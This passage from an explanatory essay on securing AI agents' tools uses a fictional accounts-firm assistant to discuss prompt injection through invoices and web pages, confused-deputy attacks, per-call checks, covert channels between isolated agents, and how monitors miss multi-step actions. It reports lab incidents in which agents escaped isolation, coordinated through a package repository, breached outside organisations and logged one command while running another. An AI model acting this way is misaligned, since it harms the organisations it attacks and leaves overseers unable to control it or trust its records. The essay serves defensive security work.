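These savings have to cover the cost of review. Exo edited itself 16 times during one long task in the game, and its model cost was $3.71, compared with $7.26 for OpenAI's Codex. If a person had reviewed each edit for ten minutes, they would have spent two hours and forty minutes to save $3.55. On AppWorld, the saving was about $0.22 per task. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, it takes about 275 tasks to cover each hour of review. A company that handles thousands of similar requests a day would recover that cost quickly, but a small firm might take weeks.

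An operator can reduce the amount of human review by sending a person only the edits that add access or affect a check, and letting software handle the rest. The operator then has to trust the software to sort the edits correctly. The software might not have sent the reorganised coding steps to a person, because that change did not obviously add access or affect a check.

The second rule forbids the assistant to make changes but lets it suggest them. If the bookkeeper often asks how late the firm pays its suppliers, the assistant could draft a fourth report type for ledger_report. The harness would save the draft in a folder from which it never runs tools. The developer would review it as she would any stranger's code, write her own tests and approve the new version with a new hash. The firm would get the report a few days later than if the assistant could change its own tools.

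## What the system can still do with tools it cannot change

Suppose the accounts firm has followed every step so far. The assistant has five tools: read_file, query_ledger, ledger_report, a fetch_page that only downloads text from suppliers' websites, and a send_email that accepts only known suppliers. The developer has reviewed all five, the harness runs only the approved versions, and the assistant can't edit its tools, permissions or notes. It can still look up what the firm pays every paper supplier and email the list to Harlow Paper.

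### Safe tools in a harmful sequence

Every tool works correctly in this case, and the argument for the two rules does not rule out the result. Reviewers who check one tool at a time miss such combinations, and checking every combination becomes impractical as the number of tools grows. Three of the firm's tools read private records and two (send_email and fetch_page) can send data out, which makes six pairs. A company with 300 tools that read private data and 100 that send data would have 30,000 pairs, before counting longer sequences. The company could instead label each kind of data and decide which destinations may receive it.

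However, data easily loses such a label. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested two control programs that check every tool call against a list of permissions. Both blocked a script from passing a record labelled as personal data directly to a destination that didn't accept such data. But when the script read the record and then put its contents into an ordinary write to the same destination, both allowed it, because the permissions covered that destination and the contents were now ordinary text with no label.

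Liu also tried two stricter policies. A *session budget* restricts where a system may send anything after it has read sensitive data. *Sealed reads* give the system a reference to a record instead of the record's text.

| Policy | Personal data copied into an ordinary write | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions checked on each call | Goes through | All 25 test workflows finished |
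| The same, with a session budget | Refused | 24 of 25 finished; the budget blocked an unrelated meeting summary |
| Sealed reads | The system never gets the text to copy | Refused to display a record when the task legitimately required it |

The accounts assistant couldn't use sealed reads for the ledger, because it has to see an entry to answer questions about it. A session budget would suit it better, but the firm would have to start a new session whenever the assistant switched from reading the ledger to writing to suppliers.

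### Untrusted text from trusted tools

Something would have to prompt the assistant to send Harlow Paper that list, and text retrieved by a tool can do so. Anthropic warns that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data". Its example is a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a project's introductory file, in which someone has planted instructions. Reading a tool's code, locking its version and checking its signature protect against harmful code in the tool, but they don't change the text it retrieves.

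Suppose an invoice from Harlow Paper contains a request for a statement of all the firm's paper purchases this year, supposedly to reconcile the accounts. The bookkeeper asks the assistant to confirm a payment date to Harlow, and the assistant includes the statement in its email. The log shows a successful call to an approved tool with an approved recipient. Because the log may contain no sign of an attack, Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them. A small, fast model can do the inspection, though it adds delay and misses some attacks.

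Training also makes models harder to mislead. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Anyone can send the firm 100 invoices, but an outsider would have more trouble than a tester seeing which wording came closest to working.

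Having a second AI system summarise the text doesn't necessarily make it safe either. Anthropic warns that the main system may trust the summary more than a raw tool result because it came from another part of the same system. The author of the original text could also have influenced the summary.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the computer's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

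The compiler and the access rules worked as intended. The compiler used its own permission to carry out a request from someone who lacked that permission, and it had no way to distinguish its permissions from the requester's. *L3M* describes prompt injection as the same problem, with a model as the deputy. The person who wrote an invoice can't read the firm's ledger, but the assistant can, and the harness applies the assistant's permissions to every call, whether the bookkeeper's question or the invoice prompted it.

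Hardy's remedy was to have each request carry its own permission. When the assistant deals with Harlow Paper, for example, the harness could limit query_ledger to Harlow's entries. A poisoned invoice from Harlow could then expose little that Harlow didn't already know. The bookkeeper would have to select the supplier himself, because an attacker can forge the name on an invoice.

PACE, the system by Li and colleagues that checks each call just before it runs, applies this idea more generally. It derives each call's permissions from the user's authenticated request, so text from a tool or the model can't add permissions. This works well for a request like "Tell Harlow when we paid invoice 2210", but it helps much less with "Deal with today's invoices", which could justify almost any call the assistant can make.

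### What an approved destination allows

In the Claude Cowork incident described earlier, Claude uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account at a permitted address. Anthropic says the sandbox worked perfectly throughout. The failure was in a filter that Anthropic had written itself, not in the standard isolation software.

The repaired filter also checks each request's credentials. It runs on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. A company that approves someone else's service might not be able to add such a check, since the service may not offer a way to tell accounts apart.

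The firm has a similar problem with fetch_page. A supplier's website may include a public forum, where strangers can post instructions for the assistant to read. The site may also have a form that publishes whatever a visitor puts in the web address, which would let the assistant leak data without sending an email. The developer could limit the tool to particular pages, such as each supplier's price list, and block any address with extra text added.

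### Cleared skills that led to restricted actions

An experiment in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) shows how often a system can attempt restricted actions while using skills from ClawHub that three scanners and the marketplace's AI judge had all rated clean. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes the control program they tested. The program sorts each command into one of 33 classes by its likely consequences. For 13 classes, such as running code from the internet or reading credentials, an agent always needs approval, however good its record.

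The test used 54 skills, at most one from each publisher, whose instructions included an action in one of those classes. Claude Sonnet 5 received each skill's instructions and a request to install it and confirm that it worked, with at most four turns per skill. It issued at least one command for 53 of the skills and attempted a restricted action for 23 of those (43%). The program blocked the action or held it for approval in all 23 cases.

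An earlier version of the paper reported only 4 cases out of 54 (7%). Taneja and Weber attribute the difference mainly to whether commands could run. In a trial with commands turned off, the agent spent its turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the installation, much as in the earlier experiment. In the new experiment, permitted commands ran in a disposable container, so the agent could get further. They had also changed how they chose the skills, and couldn't separate the two causes because they no longer had the software from the first experiment. Since both changes could have raised the number, the rise isn't evidence that agents have become more reckless.

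The 43% figure has a wide margin of error, from 30% to 58%. The program also made at least one mistake, classifying a command as destructive because of text that the agent was writing into a new file, so the true count could be 22.

These weren't necessarily attacks. Most of the attempts involved downloading and running an ordinary installer. The researchers read a sample of 100 skills with restricted actions and found no sign of malice in any that their program had correctly identified. The scanners checked for malicious skills, but an operator also has to decide which harmless-looking actions to allow on a particular computer. A bank, for example, might forbid an installer that a small software company uses every day.

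A human reviewer would probably have noticed the installation commands, and the accounts firm would have removed the shell that ran them. But reading the instructions doesn't reveal every command an agent will use. In a related test with 39 skills, only 2 of the agent's 144 commands matched the documentation exactly. Another 50 (35%) belonged to a class that didn't appear in any of the skill's code examples. All 50 were ordinary shell commands, so the agent added none from a more dangerous class in this sample.

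### Checks on each call

A check run just before a tool call can use information that no reviewer had, including the actual recipient, the text of the message and what the system has read since the user made the request. Li and colleagues designed PACE to use this information. PACE traces whether protected or untrusted material could have influenced a call, and separately checks whether the user's request authorises what the call would do.

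Across eight benchmarks and three families of models, PACE had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14 more. It reduced performance on ordinary tasks by at most three percentage points. Most of the protection came from comparing a call's effects with the user's request. In a smaller test where the attacker adapted to the defence, none of 30 attempts to exceed the user's permissions succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

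PACE detects protected text in several encodings, but it can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a secret divided into small pieces. If the assistant described a competitor's prices in its own words, PACE might not detect them, and only the comparison with the bookkeeper's request would be left to stop the call. PACE's formal guarantees apply to a stricter version than the one used in the experiments. The experimental version could restore a call after one of its checks had blocked it.

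Liu found a larger drawback when the permissions were very narrow. The two control programs allowed all reading but only those changes that matched a reference solution to the task. In 24 simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, an unprotected DeepSeek model achieved an attacker's goal four times. With the checks in place, the model made ten calls towards such goals, and the programs blocked all ten. A GPT model didn't attempt any, so the evidence for the protection comes from those ten calls.

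The programs also blocked 40 calls that were unrelated to an attack, typically because a date, title or channel name differed from the reference solution. In 13 sessions, the protected system failed a task that the unprotected one completed. A real firm doesn't have a reference solution for each request, so it would have to write broader permissions or accept more blocked calls.

#### When to stop asking for approval

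Some checks end by asking a person for approval, and the operator then has to decide when to trust the system to proceed alone. Taneja and Weber show that ten approvals without a problem are weak evidence that the system is reliable. If a system fails with probability ε each time, independently, the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − ε)ᴺ. After ten successes, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the same confidence level takes 59 successes in a row.

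Even a record of 59 successes covers only calls made while a person was checking them. If that person would have caught the bad ones, the record partly reflects the person's skill and may not predict what happens once nobody is checking. Small failure rates also add up. At 0.5% per call, a thousand unsupervised calls would produce five failures on average.

An operator can reduce the number of questions by letting ordinary commands through. The experiment with 53 skills produced 170 holds and blocks, about 3.2 per skill. A policy that allowed reading, documentation, tests and ordinary shell commands would have left 25, or about one for every two skills. But an ordinary command can be one step in a harmful sequence, so this policy makes the checks less tiring but misses some of what they could catch.

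#### What a check on one call misses

To test their program, Taneja and Weber rewrote risky commands in 59 ways that kept the same effect. The program recognised 44 of them (75%), but none of the three that spread the action over several commands. A check that looks at one email at a time has the same weakness, because the assistant could send Harlow one competitor's price a week. To detect the pattern, the harness would have to keep a record of what each supplier has received.

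Some harms are also hard to spot in a single command. The researchers found skills that gave an agent much more access to private data than its job required, although no single action looked excessive. Others sent messages to a fixed recipient without asking for confirmation. Reviewers are more likely to catch these problems if they read the whole skill before anyone uses it.

The check needs the same protection as the harness. It runs on the same computer as the agent, so an agent with a shell could edit the settings that activate it. Signed records would reveal later changes to the history, but they wouldn't prevent the agent from turning off the check.

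### Limits on the network

A limit on network access works even if the instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prepared prompt that read like routine setup instructions but also asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials.

A check against the user's request would probably have allowed this, because the user had typed it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the network and on the files Claude could read would have stopped it. For the accounts assistant, the harness could allow fetch_page to connect only to suppliers' websites and send_email only to the firm's mail server. An attacker who exploited a flaw in fetch_page would then find it harder to send the firm's files to their own server.

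The network limit wouldn't stop the email to Harlow Paper, since send_email has to reach the mail server and Harlow is a known supplier. It also wouldn't block false information in a permitted message, such as a promise to pay next week.

Stronger isolation can also make a system harder to monitor. Companies that considered Claude Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine where Cowork ran. The isolation that contained Claude also blocked that software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

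### Separate duties and small messages

*L3M* recommends that no process able to read private data should also be able to send it out. In one of its examples, a private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access. A second agent, the researcher, can search the internet but can't read the source code, and the two communicate only by messages.

Let S be the private data, M all the messages that the private agent sends, E everything the researcher sends to the outside, and Z the information that is already public. If the researcher learns about S only through M, and M has a fixed length of k bytes, then

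I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

Here I(S; E | Z) is the average amount of information about S that E gives someone who already knows Z. H(M | Z) is how uncertain that person is about M before seeing it. The answer to a yes-or-no question can carry at most one bit. The first inequality holds because the researcher can't add information about the private data by processing a message about it.

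If the private agent sends a single message padded to 200 bytes, at most 1,600 bits can leak, however many searches the researcher makes. That is too little to leak a large archive, but enough for a password or about four ledger lines like the one for invoice 2210. Ten such messages a day could leak up to 16,000 bits.

#### A reader that can give three answers

The same method can limit how much an untrusted document influences a system. A program gives the document to a separate model that cannot access private files or the network, and asks it a question with three permitted answers: yes, no and unclear. The program treats any other response as unclear and passes only the answer to the main system.

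For the accounts assistant, the question might be whether an invoice asks the firm to change a supplier's bank details. An attacker could use hidden instructions to take control of the separate model, but that model has nothing useful to misuse. With three possible answers, each reply carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the replies for a hundred invoices carry at most about 158 bits.

A small amount of information can still do serious damage. A false "no" caused by a poisoned invoice carries less than two bits, but the firm might then skip the phone call that would have exposed the fraud. The limit prevents the invoice from passing detailed instructions to the assistant, but it doesn't make the answer correct. The arrangement also fails if the main assistant reads the same invoice through read_file.

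#### Other channels

Both limits depend on the two sides having no other way to communicate. If the length of a message can vary, it carries information, which is why the researchers pad messages. Arrival time can carry information too. If the separate model could choose among eight delays that the assistant can tell apart, it could send 24 different signals instead of three, and the limit would rise from 1.58 to about 4.58 bits. Shared files, visible failures and the number of messages need the same attention.

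L3M can give the two agents different permissions, but this doesn't prove that they have no other channel. The current version doesn't enforce a limit on the total amount of information either. The researchers have designed one that would count how much private data enters an agent and how much the agent later sends. If an agent read 64 private bytes and sent two 50-byte requests, the design would put the possible leak at 64 bytes, because the agent can't reveal more than it received. L3M also lets a person give one agent both private files and network access.

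Separation is awkward for the accounts firm because the assistant's job includes telling suppliers about their invoices. One process could look up an invoice and return "paid", "unpaid" or "not found", and another could insert the result into a standard reply. But a supplier who asked why a payment was late would have to wait for the bookkeeper.

### Barriers that failed in the laboratories' tests

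In its July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a channel that their operators hadn't accounted for. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared repository of software packages. They used only the permissions they needed to install packages.

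In this part of the incident, the permissions allowed more than the operators intended. As METR understands it, the repository isn't specifically designed to keep users from communicating, so a reviewer looking for bugs in its code might have found nothing wrong. It would have been more useful to ask what each agent could write and who else could read it.

About 700 of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI says the flaws were in shared infrastructure and that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

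That suggests the environment failed. If the agents were also supposed to call the flawed software, it was a tool, and the failure was partly in the tool code. METR's investigation doesn't settle whether they were, because confirming OpenAI's account was outside its scope. Either way, locking the software wouldn't have removed a flaw that nobody knew about.

Anthropic disclosed a simpler failure later that month. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet in connection with a third-party test environment and broke into the systems of three organisations. The company attributed the internet access to a "configuration error", according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The failure was therefore in the environment's network settings,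 which a review of the tools' code wouldn't have corrected.

Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. If each incident had occupied a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them.

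Logs are less useful if the system can interfere with them. METR found that OpenAI's agents had worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries of this kind, all on a small scale. That percentage is approximate, because METR relied heavily on AI to analyse the long transcripts and warns that this analysis was often unreliable. A harness that records what the computer actually ran, in storage the agent can't reach, would provide better evidence than the agent's transcript.

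Monitoring detected some of the earlier activity at OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on duty decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

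OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls for security controls that are robust and independent of one another, and concludes that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. That is the company's own judgement after the event, and recognising a problem is only useful if somebody acts on it. The accounts firm could decide in advance that send_email will be switched off whenever an email contains entries for more than one supplier. The tool would then stay off until the person on duty had a reason to turn it back on.
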